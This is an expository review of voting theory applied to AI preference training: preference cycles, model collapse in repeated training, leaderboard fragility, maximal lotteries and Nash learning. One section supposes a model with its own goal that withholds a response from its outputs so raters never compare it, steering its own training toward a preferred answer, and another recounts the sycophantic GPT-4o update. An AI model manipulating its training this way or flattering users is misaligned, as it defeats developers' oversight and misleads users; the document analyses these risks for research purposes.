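This is also true far from the center. The plain average of the three scores is always 1/2, and so is their average weighted by the model's current probabilities, because a model that competes with itself wins half the time. Since the exponential function curves upward, the weighted average of exp(b × score) is more than exp(b/2) unless the scores are all equal. The update multiplies each probability by its own exp(b × score) and divides it by this weighted average. Together, the three multiplications raise the product of the probabilities by a factor of exp(3b/2), and the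 three divisions lower it by a larger factor, so the product falls in every round. The product is greatest when the probabilities are equal, so the model can never return to the equal mixture. The product eventually approaches zero, so at any late stage at least one option has almost disappeared from the model's output, although it may come back later.

### Collapse when the order is clear

When majority preferences don't form a cycle, the same feedback can make a model give one response almost all the time. Suppose there are only two responses and 60 percent of raters prefer the first. Its score is 0.1 higher than the other's, whatever the sampling distribution. With b = 1 and equal starting probabilities, a model trained with a fixed reference model (α = 0) gives the first response 52.5 percent of the time. With α = 0.9 the figure rises to 73 percent. With α = 1 the odds grow by about 10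 percent every round, and after 50 rounds the model gives the first response 99.3 percent of the time, although still only 60 percent of raters prefer it.

The paper proves a general version for preferences that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and in which no two responses do equally well against every opponent. If α = 1 and some samples come from a fixed source that can produce every response, the probability of the top response approaches 1. If α is below 1, that probability stays below 1 but can get arbitrarily close to it as b/(1 − α) grows.

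The paper concludes that a more diverse reference model cannot fundamentally prevent this concentration. This conclusion is too strong when α is below 1, because the original model reenters the reference in every round. In the two-response example, an original model that gave the second response twice as often would still halve the final odds of the first. A large b/(1 − α) can outweigh this effect but doesn't remove it.

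### Simulations based on human ratings

The researchers tested these predictions on HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 sets of four responses to the same prompt and built a preference matrix for each set. Of these matrices, 118 contained a cycle and 4,924 were strongly transitive. The researchers ran the update rule for 3,000 rounds on each matrix in these two groups, starting from equal probabilities, and set aside the remaining 2,455.

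In the cyclic cases, oscillations were stronger on average when α or b × λ was larger, but their size varied a lot from case to case. In the strongly transitive cases, larger values made the choice of one response nearly certain. The patterns persisted in examples where the researchers replaced each exact win share with the result of five simulated votes.

The cycles are partly a product of the method. For each pair of responses, the researchers picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in their scores on it into a win share. They might compare A with B on verbosity, B with C on correctness, and C with A on coherence. Even one person's consistent scores could produce a cycle this way, so the 118 cases are not evidence of majority cycles among raters. Huang and colleagues deliberately create cyclic test data in a similar way, by judging each pair on a different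 quality. Even with this method, fewer than 2 percent of the HelpSteer sets were cyclic.

The paper's advice also lists a larger λ among the causes of collapse, but this conflicts with one of its results. When the researchers varied λ separately, larger values left the strongly transitive cases slightly less concentrated. The theorem doesn't resolve this conflict, because its lower bound on concentration depends on λ × (1 − λ), which rises and then falls as λ grows.

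These simulations apply the formula to four probabilities and do not train a language model. They show how the rule behaves with realistic win shares, but not whether a large model, which shares its parameters across many prompts, would oscillate in the same way.

### Training on the responses people choose

A simpler loop has no reward model or penalty. The current model produces several responses, somebody picks one, and developers train the next model on the picks. This can happen without anyone planning it, when people share outputs they like and these end up in later training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) recounts an earlier proof that if users pick according to a fixed score, the model converges on the highest-scoring responses. It also presents attacks in which a platform steers a competitor's model away from what users want by corrupting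 the picks used to train it.

If users choose between two responses at a time, the update is

new probability of i = current probability of i × 2 × (average win rate of i against the current model)

The proofs in this field mostly assume transitive scores, but this formula also works when preferences form a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, the three multipliers average 1, so their product is at most 1. The product of the probabilities therefore falls until one option has almost disappeared, as in the IPO loop with α = 1.

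In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a training loop with two curators. The model's owner selects outputs for training, and the public then selects which of the new model's outputs to keep and share. Each curator has a fixed score for every response. If they share any favorites, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, the public's scores determine which of the owner's favorites survive.

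They also prove an impossibility theorem. When the two curators' sets of favorites differ, no loop of this kind can have all three of these properties:

- It keeps some responses that are favorites of only the owner and some that are favorites of only the public.
- It gives the same result if the owner and the public exchange scores.
- It reaches the same result from every starting model that can produce all the responses.

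The theorem covers only this kind of loop, with two curators whose scores never change. The owner's advantage also depends on assuming that the owner's selection alone determines the next model's output. If both selections instead fed directly into the next model, and each curator chose from a very large pool, each round would multiply a response's probability by the exponential of the sum of its two scores. The responses with the highest total would survive, regardless of who chose first.

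A loop can also preserve variety. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, consider a process that picks one of two scores at random for each selection. They prove that the favorites of both groups can survive, in roughly the proportions in which the process uses their scores. Their proof is for very large pools of candidates, and the size of the pool matters a great deal. Suppose one group makes 60 percent of the selections, the other makes 40 percent, and each always picks its own favorite if it is available. The larger group's favorite then ends up with these shares:

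| Responses in each pool | Final share of the larger group's favorite |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 68% |
| Very many | 60% |

With only two responses, the smaller group can't choose its favorite when both are copies of the alternative, and this happens more often as its favorite becomes rarer. A large pool almost always contains at least one copy of that favorite. Pairwise comparison, the usual format for preference data, is therefore the least favorable to minorities in this example.

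These models all keep people's preferences fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. They prove that if a response has a large enough early lead in both the model's output and users' preferences, it takes over completely. In one experiment, they repeatedly trained an image generator on its own outputs, with simulated users choosing the images. When the users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over. Whoever influences the early rounds can therefore have a lasting effect even without a cycle.

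When 90 percent of each round's training data came from the original images, the ten types of image stayed nearly equal in share from both starting points. Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data always leads to a single outcome, but their guarantee is very conservative. At the experiment's settings, it applies only if less than one part in ten billion of the data comes from the model.

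### Whether repeated training can reach w

The chairperson's path in the four-option legislature leads from z to w. The next table shows the IPO loop applied to the same preferences. Updates are strong (b = 20, or β = 0.05), the reference model is fixed and gives all four options equally often (α = 0), and all samples come from the current model (λ = 1).

| Round | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
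| Start | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 15.3% | 81.2% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 94.5% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 94.3% | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 47.6% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 49.3% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.1% | 84.9% |

The model follows the chairperson's path from z to y to x. At the next step, a committee would replace x with w if the chairperson proposed it. In the training loop, however, w and z both benefit from the popularity of x, and z stays slightly ahead, so the sequence repeats. The developer doesn't choose a destination, but stopping after round 1, 2 or 3 determines whether the model mostly gives z, y or x.

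Option w can never overtake z from this starting point. The update rule gives

new log(z/w) = α × current log(z/w) + (1 − α) × original log(z/w) + b × (score of z − score of w)

where z/w is the ratio of the two probabilities. With equal starting probabilities, the first two terms begin at zero. The third is never negative, by the earlier dominance argument. The log ratio therefore never falls below zero. The same holds for any option that every rater ranks below some other option, as long as both start with equal weight in the current and original models. It also holds in the simpler loop that trains on chosen responses.

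But w can become common again when α = 0, reaching almost 48 percent in round 4. The samples for that round were nearly all x, against which w and z do equally well, and z's earlier leads don't carry over. With α = 1 those leads accumulate. After two rounds with the same b, w would be about two millionths as common as z, and that ratio could never rise. So α = 1, which prevents the model from settling, also removes w most effectively.

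Repetition can also correct a bad starting point. Suppose a model can give only w or z, and both it and the original model give w a hundred times as often as z. With b = 1, one round reduces the ratio to about 61 to 1. With α = 0, the ratio stays there in later rounds, but with α = 0.9 it keeps falling, and in round 25 the model starts to give z more often than w.

### Replacing the model with any challenger that wins

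A different kind of repeated training can follow the whole path. Suppose a developer keeps one model in service and replaces it whenever raters prefer a challenger's responses more than half the time. If the current model always gives z, a challenger that always gives y wins 67 percent of the comparisons and replaces it. A model that always gives x then replaces the y model, and one that always gives w replaces the x model, each also winning 67 percent of the comparisons. The developer has recorded three improvements, but every rater prefers the original model to the final one.

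This procedure is the same as the committee's, except that the options are models, so the voting theorems apply to it directly. If the developer could build a challenger for any point in a continuous space of two or more dimensions, McKelvey's theorem implies that a series of majority votes could generally lead from any point to any other. The IPO loop differs because it updates all the responses at once against the same opponents, so any opponent that helps w helps z at least as much. Here, a challenger faces only the current model, so z is not tested against x.

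The process can reach w even if the developer isn't aiming for it. If each challenger is equally likely to give any of the other three options, a process that starts at z reaches w after 15 rounds on average. Over a long period, the deployed model gives y 40 percent of the time, z 30 percent, x 20 percent and w 10 percent.

Testing each challenger against all earlier models would prevent this. After y replaces z, a challenger that gives x beats the current model but loses to the original, so the developer rejects it. A challenger that gives w loses to both, so the process stops at y. But the rule also blocks x, which is voter 2's favorite and which no other option Pareto-dominates, and it makes the outcome depend on which models the developer built first.

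## Who chooses the comparisons in AI training

In the voting models, one chairperson decides what voters compare. AI training divides that job among several parties. Developers pick the raters and write their instructions, a model generates the responses, an algorithm may choose which pairs raters see, and users add their own votes. Each has some of the chairperson's power, and researchers have measured some of that power.

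### Developers

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists four decisions that developers make: which raters to use, what to ask them, how to check their answers and how to combine them. Developers also choose the prompts and the models that write the responses.

The question they ask can change the result a great deal. In the jailbreak tests described earlier, Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model trained on judgments of helpfulness favored harmful responses far more often than the one trained on judgments of harmlessness. (The two sets of judgments also covered different pairs, so the question may not explain the whole gap.)

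The choice of raters also affects the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved the average rating by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These raters' inconsistencies leaned in one direction, so removing them was not neutral and shifted the result the other way.

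Whether this power is a problem depends on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developers' judgment to cases the developers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public, like a "mini-legislature." OpenAI's InstructGPT team, whom Coyne quotes, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences," and it looked for raters who agreed with the researchers' labels about 75 percent of the time. When raters have the first role, a developer who controls the agenda takes nothing from them, because their job is to reproduce the developer's choices. The voting theorems are more troubling when a company presents the result as what the public wants.

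Developers also can't avoid these decisions by leaving them to the public. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) points out that someone must first decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Developers can't use society's combined values to settle those questions, because the answers determine what the combined values are.

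### Near-copies of the same answer

A developer can change the result without touching the raters or the instructions, by adding a paraphrase. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested this with short descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the descriptions and also played three types of rater:

- 40 percent liked romance best, then art, then food.
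- 30 percent liked food best, then romance, then art.
- 30 percent liked art best, then food, then romance.

A reward model trained on 1,000 of these comparisons gave romance the highest average score. Procaccia and colleagues then made a second dataset with a fourth topic, restaurants, which is nearly the same as food. This time art came first, although the raters' tastes were the same.

The paper presents this as a test of near-copies, but the three rankings also form a majority cycle. Romance beats art with 70 percent, art beats food with 70 percent, and food beats romance with 60 percent. The average win rates explain the experiment, if raters follow their rankings and treat restaurants exactly like food:

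| Topic | Score with three topics | Score after adding restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Art | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Food | 46.7% | 47.5% |

The new topic adds a win for art and a loss for romance. Copies of romance would help food in the same way, and three of them would make food rank first. A developer could therefore make any of the three topics rank first by choosing which description to paraphrase.

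Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward fitting has this weakness. The weighted remedy mentioned earlier gives each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. In one of their examples, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response shifts most of its weight to the copy, leaving it with 0.025, while the other two weights change only slightly. In the Paris experiment, the weighted version gave each topic roughly the same score with and without restaurants.

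The experiment used one prompt, simulated raters and unusually distinct topics, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to matter more as models produce more fluent paraphrases.

### Algorithms that pick the pairs

Human judgments are expensive, so developers may let an algorithm choose the pairs that seem most informative. A common idea is to skip pairs whose result is already clear, but this is risky. In the four-option legislature, the only clear result is z's unanimous win over w. If the algorithm skips that pair and samples the other five equally often, w and z have identical records, because they do equally well against x and y. The reward model then gives them the same score, even though every voter prefers z to w.

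Even a few comparisons between z and w would put z ahead again, so a selection algorithm is safer if it reduces the number of comparisons for clear pairs without dropping them entirely.

An algorithm can also do damage through the responses it samples, even if it never leaves out a pair. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* describes how the choice of sampling distribution can change rankings. This applies whether a person or a program makes the choice. A program could do this damage without anyone intending it, for example by favoring pairs that speed up training.

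### Raters with an agenda

The discussion so far has assumed that raters answer honestly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that once raters understand how developers combine their choices, developers should expect some of them to vote strategically and should design the data collection accordingly.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost as bad as possible for the group. In that case, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about. The result applies to a particular training method with linear rewards and doesn't describe what usually happens.

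A training method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, as a result, any strategyproof training method with k raters can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, which is 1 percent with 100 raters.

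Their compromise is to estimate each rater's weights separately and take the median for each feature. Suppose five raters give length the weights −2, 0, 1, 1 and 2. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 20, the average rises from 0.4 to 4, but the median stays at 1. This applies Black's median voter theorem to each feature separately. The method is approximately strategyproof if the model can vary each feature independently. It also needs many comparisons from every rater. Datasets with one label per pair from a changing crowd may not have enough.

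Other defenses try to identify unreliable raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users responses from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better one. Developers can then learn from unvetted users. But the developer decides which model is better, so a user who sincerely prefers the other one loses influence along with careless and dishonest users.

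An outsider who can insert false comparisons has similar power, and the number needed depends on how close the contest is. When two options are nearly tied, a handful can be enough. In the four-option legislature with every pair sampled equally often, false votes for w over z would have to outnumber the genuine votes on that pair before w overtook z, which means they would make up more than a seventh of the whole dataset.

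### Leaderboards

Near-ties are normal at the top of public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, users compare anonymous responses from two AI models, and the site fits Bradley-Terry scores to their votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, that set contained two. In those votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing the two votes moved that version from second place to first.

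Huang, Shen and colleagues also summarize work on deliberate manipulation, in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking. Careless voters can also affect the ranking. In another study, replacing 10 percent of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

These figures are for models of almost equal quality, where a change of leader matters little except to the companies involved. They don't show that a few votes could move a poor model to first place.

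The people who run a leaderboard and the companies that enter models have more lasting influence. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Arena votes up to April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of contests, compared with 3.3 percent for one from Reka, a smaller company. Arena had also nearly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

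Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so chance would produce a gap like this. If a company entered 27 identical copies with that margin, the best would score about 21 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

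A ranking like this scores each model on votes against many opponents, so a new leader needs a higher score but doesn't have to defeat the previous leader directly. In November 2024, a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a version of ChatGPT-4o on the 20th and another Gemini model on the 21st. This resembles a sequence of majority votes in which each challenger defeats the last winner, but scores based on a fixed set of votes can't form a cycle. The operator's power is closer to that of a developer who sets the sampling distribution.

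The votes of people who visit the site to compare chatbots can also shape how companies train the models. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70 percent increased a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of similar requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but had limited benefits on other tasks.

### A/B tests and the GPT-4o update

An A/B test is closer to a committee vote. A company gives some users a new version of a model, compares their reactions with those of people using the current version, and replaces the current version if the new one does better. It then tests the winner against the next new version. If the company looked only at which version most users preferred, this would be the procedure that can lead from z to w in three steps.

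Companies consider more than majority preference when they update a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI tests many small changes separately, combines them, runs automated evaluations and safety checks, asks experts to try the result, and then runs a small A/B test. By then, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

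On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made its model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

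The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update, and it described the release as "the wrong call." In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

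This case shows a biased signal, not a majority cycle. OpenAI describes no series of wins that led back to an earlier version. One consistent ranking could explain everything in its account, if users' immediate reactions put agreeable answers above better ones. The two problems need different remedies. Testing an update against every earlier version can block a path around a cycle, but a flattering model might have won all of those tests too, so OpenAI needed to measure something other than users' immediate reactions.

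### The model as agenda setter

When repeated training draws its candidates from the model's own output, the model influences which candidates are compared. The oscillations in the previous section arise this way without the model planning them. To exploit a cycle on purpose, the model would need to have a goal of its own, know what raters prefer, and keep pursuing the same result while training changed it.

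Suppose a model somehow had the goal of making w its most common answer in the four-option legislature. As long as raters see z, no mixture of responses can give w a higher score than z. But the model could withhold z, so that raters never get the chance to prefer it. The other three options still form a cycle. If the model gives x 90 percent of the time and w and y 5 percent each, w wins with a score of 64 percent, against 50 percent for x and 36 percent for y.

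Partial evidence suggests that models have the necessary knowledge. In the tests of AI judges described earlier, Qwen3-32B agreed with a benchmark's preferred answer in about 86 percent of the comparisons it decided. If it predicted each majority vote equally well, and its errors were independent, it would correctly predict all three contests on a path 64 percent of the time. But agreeing with a benchmark is easier than predicting how a divided group will vote, and the narrow contests in a cycle are probably the hardest to predict.

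Earlier rounds affect later ones through the model's current probabilities, even without a stored record of those rounds. The developer partly controls how much this influence persists, because it grows with λ and α, the settings that determine how much of the current model goes into the next round.

These studies provide no evidence either way on the third requirement. The update rule in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* has no term for a goal, and the experiments with repeated training didn't test for one. The studies show that a model's output can change its own later training, but not that any model has used this to steer toward a result it wanted.

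### What limits every agenda setter

All these actors lose much of their influence if developers fix the data in advance, sample responses broadly and keep the rating criteria constant.

With a fixed dataset, nobody can choose the next comparison after seeing the last result. The model can't affect its own candidates either, which corresponds to λ = 0. The convergence condition in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* then holds for every update strength if α is below 1, so repeated training settles on a single result even if preferences are cyclic.

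Broad sampling makes it harder to withhold an option. In the last example, if z makes up only 5 percent of the samples and x is reduced to 85 percent, z scores 66 percent and w scores 61 percent. When preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, no sampling distribution can change the order of the responses. This condition held in about two thirds of the partly artificial HelpSteer examples.

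Carefully designed questions and expert raters may also make a ranking more stable. MT-bench, which uses both, with a set of 80 questions, was the most stable ranking that Huang, Shen and colleagues tested. They had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes (2.7 percent) to change the top-ranked model, compared with 0.003 percent for Chatbot Arena. They suggest that the experts and the questions explain the difference, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and larger gaps between models make any ranking harder to change.

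Even with these limits, a developer remains the first agenda setter, choosing the data, the sampling and the criteria. Fixed criteria can also be wrong throughout training, as a permanent reward for thumbs-up ratings would be. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* cites several studies in which training on fresh responses from the current model worked better than training on a fixed dataset, so developers have a reason to keep letting the model's responses shape the comparisons it is trained on.

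## Training towards a random choice that nothing beats

When preferences form a cycle, a reward model can only rank the options or tie them. Training can instead aim for a random mixture of responses, with probabilities set so that no other response or mixture beats it more than half the time. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, trace the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, and propose it as a replacement for RLHF.

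### A game between two model policies

Suppose two players each choose a model policy, trying to win as often as possible. Each policy produces a response, and a randomly chosen rater picks the one they prefer. Both players have the same options, so neither can be sure of winning more than half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some random mixture of responses, called a maximal lottery, wins at least half the time against any opponent. If both players use it, neither can do better by changing policy alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

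In the four-option legislature, the maximal lottery gives x, y and z one third of the time each and never gives w:

| Opponent | When the lottery gives x | When it gives y | When it gives z | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 33% | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| x | 50% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| y | 67% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| z | 33% | 67% | 50% | 50% |

Nothing beats this mixture, and w wins only a third of its comparisons with it. Any mixture that sometimes gives w therefore wins less than half of the time against this one, so no maximal lottery can include w.

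The shares are equal here because x, y and z beat each other by equal margins. In general, when three options form a cycle, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the experiment with descriptions of Paris, romance beat art with 70 percent, art beat food with 70 percent, and food beat romance with 60 percent. The margins are 40, 40 and 20 points, so the maximal lottery gives romance 40 percent, art 20 percent and food 40 percent.

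If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that if there is none, and there are no ties, the lottery mixes at least three responses. A mixture of only two would lose to whichever of them beats the other.

### Nash learning and self-play

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the share of raters who prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent a cycle. Developers train the policy toward the equilibrium of the game, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that without the penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. This holds even if some raters are indifferent, provided those raters choose at random.

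Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that this game can be played with a single model. Their self-play method samples several responses from the current model, compares them with each other, and uses each response's share of wins as its reward. This avoids training two models against each other, which is often unstable.

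Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested self-play on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, by asking it for its favorite color. They trained it on 2,048 comparisons from simulated voters. In one test, two of every five voters ranked red first, then green, then blue, while the other three ranked blue first, then red, then green. Blue was the Condorcet winner, but red had the higher Borda count. RLHF trained the model to answer red almost every time, and self-play trained it to answer blue almost every time. When the researchers removed green from the options, RLHF also trained the model to answer blue.

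In another test, the voters' preferences formed a Condorcet cycle. Self-play produced each color about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green. With unlimited data, the three colors would have had equal scores, but a finite sample usually gives one color a slight lead. The researchers used no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so even a slight lead could push that color's probability to nearly 100 percent.

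The cyclic test would have been more informative with unequal groups, because the researchers rewarded varied output and made a tenth of each training batch an even sample of the three colors, both of which push the model toward equal shares. Blue still reached nearly 100 percent in the other test under these settings. Swamy and colleagues tried many group sizes in a simpler problem with three options, and self-play came close to the correct mixture each time.

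The test with a Condorcet winner doesn't show that developers need a lottery, because fitting a reward model to majority labels, as Xiao and colleagues recommend, would also have put blue first. A lottery gives a different result only when there is no Condorcet winner, and nobody knows how often that happens among human raters.

### The link to the uncovered set

Political scientists studied this game before AI researchers did, as a model of elections. Two parties choose platforms, possibly at random, and care only about winning. *Social Choice and Electoral Competition in the General Spatial Model* (Banks, Duggan and Le Breton, 2003) reviews what theorists have proved about the parties' choices. For a finite list of options without ties, Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved that there is exactly one equilibrium and that it uses only uncovered options. Another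 team proved the same independently. Bhaskar Dutta and Laslier extended the second result to majority relations with ties, using McKelvey's definition of covering.

Banks and colleagues had earlier proved the same for continuous policy spaces, provided that an equilibrium exists. Whether one exists for a finite number of voters was still an open problem when they wrote. If one exists and preferences are Euclidean, every platform the parties use lies within 4r of the center of the yolk, by McKelvey's bound.

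A maximal lottery never uses a covered option, by the dominance argument from the discussion of reward models. Every option that the lottery uses must win exactly half of its comparisons with the lottery. If x covers y, x beats y and does at least as well as y against every other option. If the lottery used y, x would therefore win more than half of its comparisons with the lottery, and the lottery would lose to x.

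This argument requires each contest to count only as a win or a loss. Nash learning normally counts the share of raters, and then the lottery can use covered options. Suppose five raters rank four responses as follows:

- One ranks them a, b, c, d.
- One ranks them b, c, a, d.
- One ranks them c, d, b, a.
- Two rank them d, a, b, c.

Response a beats b and c, while b beats only c, so a covers b. All the contests end 3–2 except b's 4–1 win over c. The maximal lotteries are:

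| What counts in each contest | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 33% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of raters | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

When the lottery is computed from shares, it gives b some probability and gives none to the response that covers b. To get the theorem's guarantee, developers would have to round the preference model's estimates to wins and losses, which would make the result sensitive to errors in close contests.

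Two weaker guarantees hold for both versions. If every rater prefers one response to another, the lottery never uses the worse one, because the dominance argument then works with shares too. The lottery also stays inside the top cycle, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues see as the relevant standard when no single response beats all others. This second guarantee excludes nothing in McKelvey's plane, because the top cycle there contains every point.

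### Why simple updates circle, and how to make them settle

Self-play multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its win rate against the current model. This is the repeated IPO loop with α = 1 and λ = 1. When preferences form a cycle, the model spirals away from the equal mixture, which is the maximal lottery, and never reaches it.

The average of all the models produced during training does approach the random choice that nothing beats. Self-play is a "no-regret" method: over many rounds, no fixed response would have won noticeably more often against the successive models than the models themselves did. A model wins half of its comparisons with itself, so each response's average win rate against the successive models is at most slightly above one half. This is also the response's win rate against the average model, so no response can beat the average model by much. For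 the four-option legislature, with equal starting probabilities and an update strength of b = 0.1, a standard bound implies that after 1,000 rounds no option can win more than 53 percent of its comparisons with the average model.

Swamy and colleagues' experiment with a simulated four-legged robot shows the difference between the average and the current model. They defined a cyclic preference over the robot's final position, in which each direction lost to the directions just ahead of it. During training, the final position moved around in full circles. The positions together resembled the maximal lottery, but each model along the way favored one direction.

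To use the average, a developer has to keep the earlier models and pick one at random for each response, or train a new model to imitate the mixture. The practical version of Swamy and colleagues' method keeps the single model that does best on validation data, but the proof about the average doesn't cover that model.

The other remedy is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, and the IPO loop with α = 0 and λ = 1 would settle there. Whether training reaches it depends on the update strength. Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that a closely related procedure converges if preferences are close enough to following a single score, relative to the strength of the penalty. For Condorcet's three equal groups, their condition is b < 6, or β above about 0.17.

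To handle stronger updates, they add a second penalty that keeps each new model close to the previous one. At strength b = 20, where the plain loop keeps circling, their theorem then guarantees that the distance from the equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, shrinks by about 8 percent per round. However, each round requires sampling from a blend of the latest model and the reference model, which is hard to do exactly with language models.

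The penalty also moves the equilibrium away from the maximal lottery. If the reference model gives each option equally often and β = 0.1, the equilibrium in the four-option legislature is 27 percent x, 35 percent y, 33 percent z and 5 percent w. With β = 0.05, w's share falls to 1 percent.

### Objections to maximal lotteries

A lottery can give different answers to the same question, which *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers undesirable where people need consistent and reliable answers. But language models already choose their responses at random, and a maximal lottery adds variety only when there is no Condorcet winner. In that case a majority prefers some alternative to whatever fixed answer is chosen, and in the color test RLHF's fixed answer was arbitrary. A developer who needs consistency could draw one response from the lottery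 and always use it, but that response would also lose to some alternative.

The lottery can give a minority's preferred response no chance at all. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that if slightly more than half of raters prefer one of two responses, the lottery always gives that one, and if a few raters change their minds and the majority flips, it always gives the other. Nash learning preserves minority preferences only when there is no Condorcet winner, although Liu, Long and colleagues present it as a way to preserve them. Even then, each response's probability depends on margins of victory instead of the sizes of groups.

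Kim and colleagues propose choosing each response with a probability close to the share of raters who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal those shares, but they do set upper limits on them. People who rank a response first prefer it to every other, so their share of the population can't exceed the response's lowest win rate. In the Paris example, the limits are 40 percent for romance, 30 for art and 30 for food. These add up to 100, so they must be the actual shares. The maximal lottery instead gives 40, 20 and 40. The drawback of the proportional method is that a response that 10 percent of people love and everyone else hates can appear a tenth of the time.

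Kim and colleagues also note that maximal lotteries aren't monotonic, which means a response can lose probability by gaining support. Suppose a quarter of the people who now rank romance first had originally ranked art first, romance second and food third. The lottery would then have given romance a 50 percent probability. When those people move romance to first place, its probability falls to 40 percent, because romance's larger lead over art increases food's probability.

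A maximal lottery can also leave people less satisfied on average than another choice would. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study users who value each response between 0 and 1 and choose between two responses according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own, in which a response's score is k times its value. The number k measures how reliably users pick the response they value more. (The paper calls it β.)

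Suppose k = 5. For 90 percent of users, response a is worth 0.05 and response b is worth 0. For the other 10 percent, a is worth 0 and b is worth 1. The majority prefers a only slightly, so it picks a 56 percent of the time, while the minority picks b more than 99 percent of the time. Response a still wins 50.7 percent of comparisons overall, so the lottery always gives a. Average satisfaction is then 0.045, compared with 0.1 if it always gave b.

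Gölz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the best achievable average satisfaction is about k/2 times what Nash learning achieves, or about 2.5 times when k = 5. No method can guarantee better if each user makes only one comparison, so this loss comes from the comparisons rather than the lottery. For reward models, the worst-case ratio is at least about k, and it can grow exponentially with k when the trained model must stay close to a reference model. The k/2 guarantee is weak if people reliably choose the response they prefer even when they barely care, because k is then large.

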